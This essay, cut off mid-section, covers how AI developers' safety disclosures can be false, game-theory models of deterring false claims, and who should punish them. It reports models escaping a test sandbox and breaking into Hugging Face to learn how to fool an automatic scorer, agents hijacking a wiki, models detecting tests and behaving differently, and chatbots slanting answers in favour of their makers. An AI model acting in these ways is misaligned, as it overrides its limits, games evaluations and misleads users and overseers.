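# Enforcing truthful safety disclosures by AI developers, and who should hold the power to punish false ones

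## What AI developers disclose about safety, and how it can be false

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish a good deal about the safety of their products, including what a new model can do, which hazards they tested it for, what protections they added, and what went wrong. Any such statement, to the public or to an authority, is a safety disclosure. Some are voluntary, while California and the European Union now require others. Governments, customers and investors rely on them because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence. The developer also has a financial stake in what it discloses, which is why people argue about who should be able to punish it for false disclosures.

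OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made every main kind of safety disclosure in 2026. The most detailed kind is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the system card for GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was the company's first to be rated "Critical" for hacking ability. It also reported that the model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

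A safety framework sets out in advance which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts risks into tiers under headings such as cyber offence and loss of control, and includes a chapter on how the company may amend the framework. Incident reports describe events that have already happened. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

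Capability claims can be as short as a sentence. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) told the public that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. Benchmark claims give ability a score, such as Astra's 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, reported in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

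### Five ways a disclosure can fail

The most obvious failure in a disclosure is an untrue statement, which need not be a lie. OpenAI said in its July report that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to a hacking test they were taking. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, then analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the models at work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the groups concluded instead that the models could already produce the answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had called its first account preliminary, and it provided the transcripts used to correct that account.

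A material omission leaves out something that would change the reader's mind. According to researchers cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, OpenAI's agents took over parts of a German programming wiki in May 2026, making more than 15,000 edits and using the pages to swap tactics. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI replied that the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so did not belong in a report on it. The company also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

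Selective reporting can mislead even when every published figure is accurate. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* retells an older case from press reports, in which Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark and released a different version. If so, the score was accurate for a version that the public never received.

A broken promise is different because the statement was about the future. In a framework published in August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that one week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose work is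 making such accusations, but the numbers and xAI's reply are both on record.

The dispute is often over what the promise meant. The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model of that hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

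Finally, a developer can change a published text without notice. In March 2025 Meta replaced its safety framework file with a different one under the same version number. The old file covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones in existence, while the new one covered only those that exceeded them. Developers can easily disclose their changes instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models opens with a dated list of corrections, including figures labeled with the wrong model's name, and the OpenAI (2026) card for GPT-6 Astra has similar dated notes.

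The law treats these failures differently because they wrong the reader in different ways. A court can check a statement of fact against the facts on the day the developer made it. It can't check a promise that way, so breaking one normally counts as deception only if the developer never meant to keep it. But a contract or statute can make a promise binding, as California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, does for safety frameworks. SB 53 also separately forbids misleading statements about compliance.

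Silence is usually lawful unless the developer had a duty to speak or the silence turns what it did say into a half-truth. Selective reporting tends to fall under the second exception, which depends on the impression the chosen results leave. The wiki case shows why the duty to speak matters. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. A company may also generally edit its own documents without announcing the changes, unless it has a duty to give notice.

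A mandatory disclosure about one subject can also expose a false claim about another. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns clients that plaintiffs and regulators can compare a mandatory filing about training data with the company's public claims.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers know the most about what their models can do and what risks they carry. Outsiders see what developers choose to show. For example, OpenAI claims in its summary that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. The figure comes from a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because they don't have the tasks.

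Sometimes users cannot tell which model they are using. When Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model in February 2026, the mode scored more than double what Gemini 3 Pro had on a reasoning test. Gallagher's group asked for new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That may be right, but outsiders have no way to verify it.

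*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) concluded that without better information, policymakers and experts cannot assess a system's risks for themselves. The METR and Redwood analysis showed that better access helps, though OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. But Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it, which remains a problem even for an inspector with the full training logs.

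Developers often don't know what their own agents have done. OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack about a week after the attack peaked. By mid-October, its public list of misbehaving agents had grown to 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most dated from May or June and that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. A developer can therefore report in good faith that there have been no serious incidents, and be wrong.

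Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Surgery is an example, because patients who recover from an operation may never learn whether they needed it. Much of AI safety is similar. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year without incident cannot tell whether its safeguards against helping to build a biological weapon work, or whether nobody has yet made a serious attempt to get past them. Markets usually discipline sellers because disappointed customers go elsewhere, but that discipline is weak when customers cannot tell that a product has fallen short.

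Outsiders can check some claims themselves. They can attack a released model's safeguards or rerun a public benchmark, and anyone with two versions of a safety framework can compare them.

### How often disclosures fall short

Counting false claims would need evidence from inside the companies, so researchers have instead counted what public documents allow. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared them side by side. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced their commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, 710 entries in all, and called a change material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the text binds them, what they disclose or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the developer's own account of the revision, such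 as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

xAI published no account for any of its four pairs. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The developers' accounts passed over 118 of them entirely, or 30%. For another 134 the account named the general area but gave neither the substance nor the direction of the change. Under Zhu's strict definition those count as silent too, which gives (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%.

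Four developers have changed their safety policies without fully disclosing or explaining the changes. Google DeepMind's framework defined one danger level as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure, and Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause, and did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog. In 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its pledge to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical honesty threshold in its earlier framework with a qualitative standard, without explanation.

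Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unannounced on the strict count, compared with 33% and 30% on the lenient count. So they were about as likely to mention an area they had loosened as one they had tightened, but less likely to say that they had loosened it than to say that they had tightened it.

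These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhu did the first coding and most of the cross-checks with Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, and no second person coded the texts independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate barely changed. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%.

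Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. People who write a changelog may record the broad themes they had in mind and miss the details, although that alone would not explain why changelogs cover weakenings less well. The writers may also be more enthusiastic about the new measures they are adding. A patient reader could still find the changes by comparing the old and new texts. But the study shows that a reader who trusts the summary will get too favorable an impression of the changes.

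In an earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen AI companies on eight voluntary commitments made in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on material it had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average for this was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

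A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. A company may have sound reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Scores can also be too high, because they rest on the companies' own documents, which nobody checked. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about intent, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. Its lasting finding is that the White House obtained public promises without giving the public a way to see whether companies kept them.

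Evidence of intent has to come from older industries, whose internal documents eventually became public. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways firms can keep evidence of risk from having an effect. Firms can influence which research takes place, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk. Investigators can use this typology to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how often AI companies do any of these things.

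The influence on research is the hardest to police, because a company that never runs a test has no result to misstate, omit or select from. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI argued that the contested safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The measurement problem may well be real, but outsiders cannot tell whether a test is missing because it is too hard to build or because nobody wanted to build it.

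Companies have reason not to want answers to some safety questions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said its rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Lawsuits eventually exposed the information tobacco companies had hidden, but only after great damage to public health. Public documents can reveal a pattern like Zhu's, but proving intent generally requires the power to demand private documents.

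### Four powers, and who might punish

That power to demand documents is part of detecting a breach. Debates about AI often fail to distinguish detecting a breach from setting the rule, judging whether someone has broken it, and punishing them. The governance scholar Mark Bovens, on whom Rost draws, holds that an organisation is accountable when others can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Bovens groups judging with punishing and takes the rule as given. For AI developers, all four powers are worth distinguishing because different people could hold each one.

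For company accounts in the United States, a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting standards, outside auditors check the books against them, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the system. In the Codex dispute, by contrast, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and found itself in compliance. A small watchdog identified the possible violation from public documents, and no independent body could judge the matter before the model shipped. OpenAI also drew up its own scheme for reporting misbehaving models after the wiki affair, as Kobie (2026) describes in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

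Someone who holds one of these powers may lack the others. A journalist can uncover a false claim but have no power to fine anyone, while an official who can impose fines may never learn that the claim was false. Even a state attorney general who believes that a developer misled the public must persuade a court, as California's must in the case covered by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

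A sanction is any loss that someone imposes on a developer because of a false claim, and sanctioning power is the authority or practical ability to impose one. There are three main candidates to hold it. Users and other private parties, such as investors and employees, can take their money or labour elsewhere and sometimes sue for damages. Public regulators can levy fines. Independent bodies, perhaps licensed by the state, could withhold or withdraw a certificate that the developer needs or wants. Some people argue against creating any new power because, in their view, existing fraud and consumer protection law already applies to a company that lies about safety.

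## How a penalty changes what a developer reports

A penalty makes disclosures more truthful only if it changes what developers choose to publish, whoever imposes it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people will do, offers a way to work out how large a penalty has to be and when it will backfire. The analysis starts with the simplest case, in which there is no penalty.

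### When a false claim costs nothing

Suppose a developer knows whether its model is safe but its customers do not. The developer can publish any statement without penalty, and nobody can check it, which makes the statement what economists call cheap talk. If the developer wants customers to believe the model is safe regardless of the truth, it will always say "safe". Customers can work this out, so they ignore the statement. A developer whose model is safe then has no way to show it, and both it and its customers are worse off.

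Cheap talk can carry some information when the developer's interests overlap with its customers'. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the developer will then reveal only a range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose safety scores run from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the developer wants customers to believe a score 10 points above the true one. It would inflate any exact score, so customers can rely only on vaguer messages, such as "below 30" and "above 30", which they will read as about 15 and about 65. A developer with a true score of 30 wants customers to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with lower scores prefer the low message, and those with higher scores prefer the high one. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, customers can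 learn nothing from its messages.

AI developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but their interests diverge most just before a launch, when a worrying result could cost the developer months of sales.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) added a cost that rises with the size of the lie, such as a fine after a random audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a plain dislike of lying. Almost everyone in the model still exaggerates, because readers expect exaggeration and discount every claim. A developer who told the exact truth would therefore look worse than it is. Because of this discounting, readers are not fooled on average.

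Readers can still recover the truth about developers with low scores, because each exaggerates by a predictable amount. Developers with high scores can exaggerate only until they reach the top of the scale, so they all claim the top score and readers can't tell them apart. A larger penalty for lying shrinks this group and brings claims closer to the truth, but no finite penalty eliminates the group as long as the scale has a top. Many safety claims have a top, such as a statement that a model passed every test.

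A penalty can prevent most unsupported certificates without making every company fully truthful. In a simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), companies declared how they would use an AI system, and could win a certificate by overstating the share of low-risk uses. Without a penalty, they were truthful in 2.4% of 500 invented cases, and the rate of certificates that their real use did not support was 46%. A penalty that grew with the misstatement, scaled at ten times the certificate's value, cut that rate to 0.21%, almost the same as under fully truthful declarations. Making companies completely truthful required a penalty of 1.3 times the certificate's value in the median case, but 939 times in the worst. Every misstatement in the simulation counted against the company, whereas a real authority has to discover it first.

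### When a lie stops paying

The standard way to bring in detection comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from the alternatives. Applied to a developer considering a false claim, this takes four quantities:

- G is the gain from the false claim.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and proves it.
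- F is the fine.
- L is the profit on sales lost when the falsehood comes out.

A developer that lies gains G for certain and loses F + L with probability p, so on average it ends up with G − p(F + L). If telling the truth brings zero, lying does not pay when

G ≤ p(F + L).

This assumes that punishment falls only on liars. In practice an authority will sometimes punish an honest developer by mistake. If that happens with probability q, and customers believe the mistaken finding, honesty brings an average loss of q(F + L). The developer now compares G − p(F + L) with −q(F + L), and lying does not pay when

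G ≤ (p − q)(F + L).

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derived the same kind of condition for offences in general. Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence because a developer that may be fined anyway gains less from honesty.

Suppose a false safety claim would earn a developer $200 million, and exposure would not cost it any sales (G = $200 million, L = 0). A $1 million fine cannot deter this lie. Even if the authority caught every liar and never made a mistake, the developer would still gain $199 million. If the fine were instead 3% of turnover, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would face a fine of $600 million. That would deter the lie only if p − q were at least 200/600, or one third. These two fines are close to the maximums in Californian and European law on advanced models, respectively.

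The table shows the gap between p and q needed to deter the same $200 million lie under other assumptions.

| Fine (F) | Profit on lost sales (L) | Smallest p − q that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | Impossible |
| $1 million | $400 million | 50% |
| $600 million | $0 | 33% |
| $600 million | $400 million | 20% |
| $4 billion | $0 | 5% |

Lost sales can therefore make up for a small fine, but only if they are large. With a $1 million fine, even certain detection deters the developer only if lost sales would also cost it at least $199 million in profit. If detection is rare, the fine has to be very large, and at a 5% gap it would be a fifth of the developer's annual turnover.

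Becker pointed out that the state could save money by investigating rarely and fining heavily, because investigators cost money and fines do not. If a developer cares only about the average outcome, halving the chance of punishment (p) and doubling the fine (F) leaves deterrence unchanged. Kaplow and Shavell add that fines are limited by what the offender can pay. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, but in his model this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk. Severity deters more when offenders dislike risk.

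The timing of detection matters too. Becker's condition, as applied here, lets the developer keep the gain after exposure. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on auditing the reasoning of AI agents, analyses a case in which detection also blocks the gain. If we ignore the cost of preparing the reports and assume no mistaken punishment, the condition becomes G ≤ p(G + F + L). The $600 million fine then deters lying at a detection probability of 25% instead of 33%. A checker who examines claims before launch can therefore miss more lies than one who examines them after the sales and still deter lying, but the $1 million fine would still require a detection probability of 99.5%.

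### Why reputation and mistakes complicate the sum

L is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Marsili (2025) explains in *How online misinformation works* that a damaged reputation deters lying only if people detect the lie and the damage outweighs the benefit. People also judge honest mistakes more leniently than lies, and speakers exploit this by choosing wording they can later disown. Vague safety frameworks make that easier. When OpenAI conceded that part of its framework was "ambiguous", customers who heard about the dispute had no clear breach to react to. Ambiguity reduces both p and L, even when it is unintentional.

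*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives a reason why reputation alone may never produce full honesty. In its model, an AI agent tells a user how likely it is to complete a task and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would treat each failure as bad luck, so an agent could safely bluff. Universal honesty therefore can't last in the model. A developer's customers face a similar problem when a safeguard fails, because a false assurance and an honest misjudgment may look the same from outside. Someone who can read the developer's internal test results has a better chance of telling them apart.

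Raising p can also raise q. Suppose an authority imposing the $600 million fine punishes 40% of liars and 5% of honest developers. The gap of 35 percentage points is just enough to deter lying. If the authority then accepts weaker evidence and punishes 50% of liars but 20% of honest developers, the gap falls to 30 points and lying pays again. The average cost to an honest developer also rises from $30 million to $120 million. Better evidence, such as access to test logs, can raise p without raising q.

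### The option of saying nothing

Besides lying or telling the truth, a developer can say nothing, which the law usually permits. But customers can draw conclusions from silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that under certain conditions those conclusions force everyone to disclose, a result known as unravelling.

Suppose developers can prove their safety scores, which again run from 0 to 100, but cannot lie about them. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average score, 50, so developers above 50 would publish. Customers would then realise that the silent ones all scored below 50 and would assume 25, so developers above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers end up fully informed without any law requiring disclosure.

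The argument needs several assumptions, and AI safety strains most of them:

- *Developers can prove what is true.* *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling depends on the sender being able to prove any true claim. A developer can prove a score on a public benchmark much more easily than it can prove that a model has no dangerous ability.
- *Everyone wants to look better in the same direction.* Grossman and Milgrom both assumed this, according to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024). It may fail for AI, because a high score for hacking ability attracts some customers and alarms others.
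- *Customers know that the developer has the evidence.* In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, some silent companies really have nothing to report, and companies with bad news hide among them.
- *Customers notice silence and draw the right conclusion.* They may simply never look for a missing test.

Dye's point is especially relevant because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has run a given test. Suppose half of all developers have no score, and customers can't tell which half. Developers with scores below about 41 will then stay silent, because customers can't distinguish them from developers that never tested and will treat silence as a score of about 41.

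Publishing can also cost a developer money, for instance by helping competitors. If that cost equals the value of 10 points, developers with scores below 20 stay silent and customers assume they score 10. But Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that a cost doesn't always prevent unravelling. Everyone may still disclose if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because customers will then assume that a silent company is hiding a disaster. They also found many negative surprises in companies' published earnings forecasts, which wouldn't occur in models with a single fixed cost. They explain these surprises by disclosure costs that differ between companies and are hidden from outsiders. Companies evidently publish bad news sometimes, though investors can check an earnings forecast within months.

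A penalty for lying can either discourage silence or encourage it. A heavy and reliable penalty makes claims believable, so developers with good results have more reason to publish, and customers have more reason to distrust those that stay silent. Milgrom and John Roberts cited penalties for perjury and false advertising to justify their assumption that companies do not lie. But if customers don't react to silence, the penalty makes silence the best way to hide bad news. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this effect in a game for AI agents that mix checkable and uncheckable claims. Punishing provable lies makes omission, selective disclosure and vague persuasion relatively more attractive.

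The earlier example, with its $600 million fine, illustrates the danger. A lie brings the developer $200 million before any fine. Silence leaves customers unsure and might bring, say, $100 million, while admitting that the model is unsafe brings nothing. If the authority catches 20% of liars and makes no mistakes, a lie brings $200 million − $120 million = $80 million on average, so the developer stays silent. Any detection probability above one sixth will stop the lie, which is half of what deterrence required before, but no detection probability will bring out the truth, because silence still brings $100 million without the risk of a fine.

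Mistakes can also keep developers with safe models silent. Such a developer gains $200 million by truthfully saying its model is safe, but it risks a wrongful fine. If q is above one sixth, it does better by saying nothing.

Compulsory disclosure removes this option by penalizing silence. An authority can see at once that a required report is missing, so a fine of just over $100 million would make total silence unprofitable, while a $1 million fine would not. Leaving one bad result out of a long report is much harder to detect.

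Requiring disclosure can also push a developer back into lying. Kaplow and Shavell note that people who can choose between several offences pick the one that leaves them with the most after the expected penalty. Suppose the law imposes a $150 million fine for silence, but the authority still catches only 20% of liars. Silence now costs the developer $50 million overall, telling the truth brings nothing, and lying still brings $80 million. A duty to disclose therefore makes detecting false statements more important.

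### Why the largest fine is not always the best

Even if high fines cost little to impose, research on false advertising gives reasons to limit them. One is that companies may be unsure about their own products. *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014) considers companies that know their product is probably good and could pay to find out for certain. A huge fine would stop them from saying anything they had not confirmed, even when their educated guess would help buyers and confirming it would cost more than it was worth. Corts concludes that the best fine can be limited. AI developers are often unsure too, but the argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, since a test can protect people other than the buyer.

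An authority could also penalise claims that a company has not tested, even if they turn out to be true. Corts (2013) found that this often informs buyers better than a ban on false claims alone. For AI developers, it would address a gap in the deterrence condition, because proof that a developer never ran a test may be available long before proof that the model is unsafe. It would not stop a developer from skipping the test and making no claim.

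Two further results come from markets where companies compete or set prices strategically. Janssen and Roy (2019) found in *Regulating Product Communication* that a higher fine for lying can lead competing firms to disclose too much rather than too little. Rhodes and Wilson (2018) identified conditions in *False advertising* under which the best policy tolerates some false claims. Both papers weigh effects on prices and purchases, but a false claim about a safeguard against biological weapons could harm people who never bought the product, so tolerating it is harder to justify.

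### Lower fines for developers that come forward

An authority can also offer a smaller fine to anyone who reports their own violation. Kaplow and Shavell modelled how small that fine should be. In their model, an offender who confesses always pays a fine r and faces no investigation, while one who keeps quiet pays a fine F with probability p. Offenders therefore confess if r is no more than pF. Setting r equal to pF gets them to confess without making the offence more attractive, because its expected cost stays the same.

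With the $600 million fine, a one-third chance of detection and no mistakes or lost sales, the reduced fine r is $200 million. A developer that lied and then confessed would pay its entire $200 million gain in the fine. If the reduced fine were $150 million, the developer could lie, confess and keep $50 million. If it were $300 million, nobody would confess. The discount also depends on how likely the authority is to catch developers who don't confess. If that chance were 20%, developers would confess only if the reduced fine were $120 million or less, which is too little to deter the lie.

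Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it need not investigate offenders who confess, and offenders who dislike risk face a fixed penalty instead of an uncertain one. When companies can report violations of varying seriousness, the authority should most often investigate those that report none. If investigations sometimes go wrong, only innocent companies end up paying the full fine, because every guilty one confesses. This result assumes a perfectly designed scheme, but it's a reason to keep q low even when self-reporting works well.

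Lost sales discourage developers from reporting themselves. A developer that confesses in public is certain to lose profit L, whereas one that keeps quiet loses it only if caught, with probability p. It will therefore confess only if r + L ≤ p(F + L), where F is the full fine and r is the reduced fine for confessing. With a $600 million fine, $400 million in lost profit and a one-third chance of detection, keeping quiet costs $333 million on average. Confessing costs at least $400 million, even if the authority waives the fine entirely. The authority could let developers report in confidence, but customers would then lose the information. Alternatively, customers could learn to treat developers that come forward more kindly than those that get caught.

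The model also assumes that developers know what they have done. Many of the misbehaving agents on OpenAI's list went unnoticed for months, and a developer that expects to be penalized for whatever it finds has a reason not to look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, a rule that shields developers from some liability. Companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them could receive reduced penalties or immunity. Some serious or bad-faith cases would be excluded, which matters because immunity for a deliberate lie would let the developer keep what it gained. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that incident reporting may work better when combined with safe harbours or other incentives.

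### What each punisher would bring

Those who could punish false claims differ on every quantity in the deterrence condition. Customers control the lost business, L, but rarely have the evidence to detect a false claim. A regulator can impose the penalty, F, and can raise the probability of detection, p, if the law lets it demand documents. An independent body with access to a developer's systems may detect more false claims than either, and withdrawing a certificate that customers insist on would cost the developer sales. Courts applying existing fraud law require strong proof, which protects honest developers but lets more dishonest ones escape punishment.

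These powers can also work together. p multiplies the sum of F and L, so a body that only detects false claims strengthens every sanction that others can impose, provided it shares what it finds.

Becker, like Kaplow and Shavell, assumes an authority that sets penalties for the good of society. Real punishers have their own interests, which change p and q. A competitor gains from an accusation whether or not it is true. A customer who depends on a model may prefer not to know that its safety claims were false. An official who wants the industry to grow may be slow to investigate it. An auditor paid by the developer risks losing the contract by reporting a violation.

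## The case for users, investors, employees and the press

People who want private parties to punish false safety disclosures argue that those who bear the loss have a reason to act that a salaried official lacks. Customers pay for a product that is less safe than they believed, and shareholders pay too much for the stock. A company can lobby one agency or wait for a friendlier government, but it can't lobby or outwait hundreds of millions of customers. Private parties also don't have to wait for politicians to act. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale, and private groups, like some states, have gone to court instead.

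*Quit ChatGPT* (2026), an opinion piece in The Guardian, makes the same case for boycotts. It argues that the great boycotts of the past succeeded because anyone could take part just by buying a different coffee or beer.

### Leaving, alone or together

Most individual users can leave a chatbot easily. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 survey of 237 users, found that they routinely used two or three chatbots. Someone who already has a rival's app can switch in minutes.

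Businesses find it harder to switch because they configure coding tools such as Claude Code, give them permissions and build them into the systems that test and release their software, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes. Even so, a startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, saving several million dollars. But Lindy moved because of price, which businesses see on their bills every month, whereas they may never learn that a system card was false.

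The best-measured boycott of an AI company is QuitGPT. It began in early 2026 after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a pro-Trump political fund, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI took on Pentagon work after Anthropic refused terms that could have allowed surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "technical safeguards" would prevent abuse. Many people did not believe him, which helped the boycott grow, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), though nobody had shown his assurance to be false.

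*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February at almost four times the previous day's rate. Yet the number of Americans using the app each day was only about 2% lower than a week earlier. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even a fourfold rise can be a tiny share of its users. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on 27 February and by another 25% the next day, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

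Some of the shift lasted. Card payments by 28 million US consumers showed that Claude's paying customers increased by about 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The boycott was not the only cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, noted that Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the App Store's top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. ChatGPT also kept growing worldwide and passed a billion monthly users in May.

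Altman responded by admitting that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and promising to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Few regulators could have won a concession within days. Since daily use had barely fallen, Altman may have worried more about OpenAI's reputation than about lost customers. Many of those who left may never have paid. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether quitting the free version might help OpenAI by saving it computing costs, though it could also shake investors' confidence.

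A boycott is also a poor way to punish false disclosures, because customers can leave an honest company over an unpopular decision and stay with a dishonest one. People left ChatGPT over political donations and a military contract, not over any of the 252 changes to safety frameworks that Zhu found developers had failed to explain.

Users who ask a chatbot about such a controversy may also get a slanted answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to treat their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did. In one answer, which the paper chose as an extreme example, an OpenAI model told the user not to boycott the company.

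### Suing over a misleading claim

A lawsuit, unlike a boycott, can force a company to hand over internal documents. American consumers already have a legal basis for suing over false safety claims. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these laws generally give consumers a private right of action, so individuals can sue as well as the state. Under the federal standard that many of these laws resemble, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer's reading of it is reasonable, and it concerns something that matters to the consumer's choice. A plaintiff could win under this standard without proving that the developer lied on purpose.

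Many states also make it easier for consumers to sue by letting courts order a losing company to pay their legal fees, or award them a minimum sum or a multiple of their loss. But private enforcement depends on politics more than its supporters suggest, because legislatures create these rights and can take them away. Gillis and colleagues report that industry lobbying has weakened many of the laws. Five states bar consumers from recovering legal fees, two make consumers who lose pay the company's fees, and Mississippi has added so many restrictions that little of the right to sue remains.

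On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's version, CBS News reported. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Since 2004, however, California has let private plaintiffs sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a disaster that hasn't happened. The complaint also relies on executives' public warnings about catastrophe. If it succeeds, other executives may give fewer warnings.

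### Investors who paid too much

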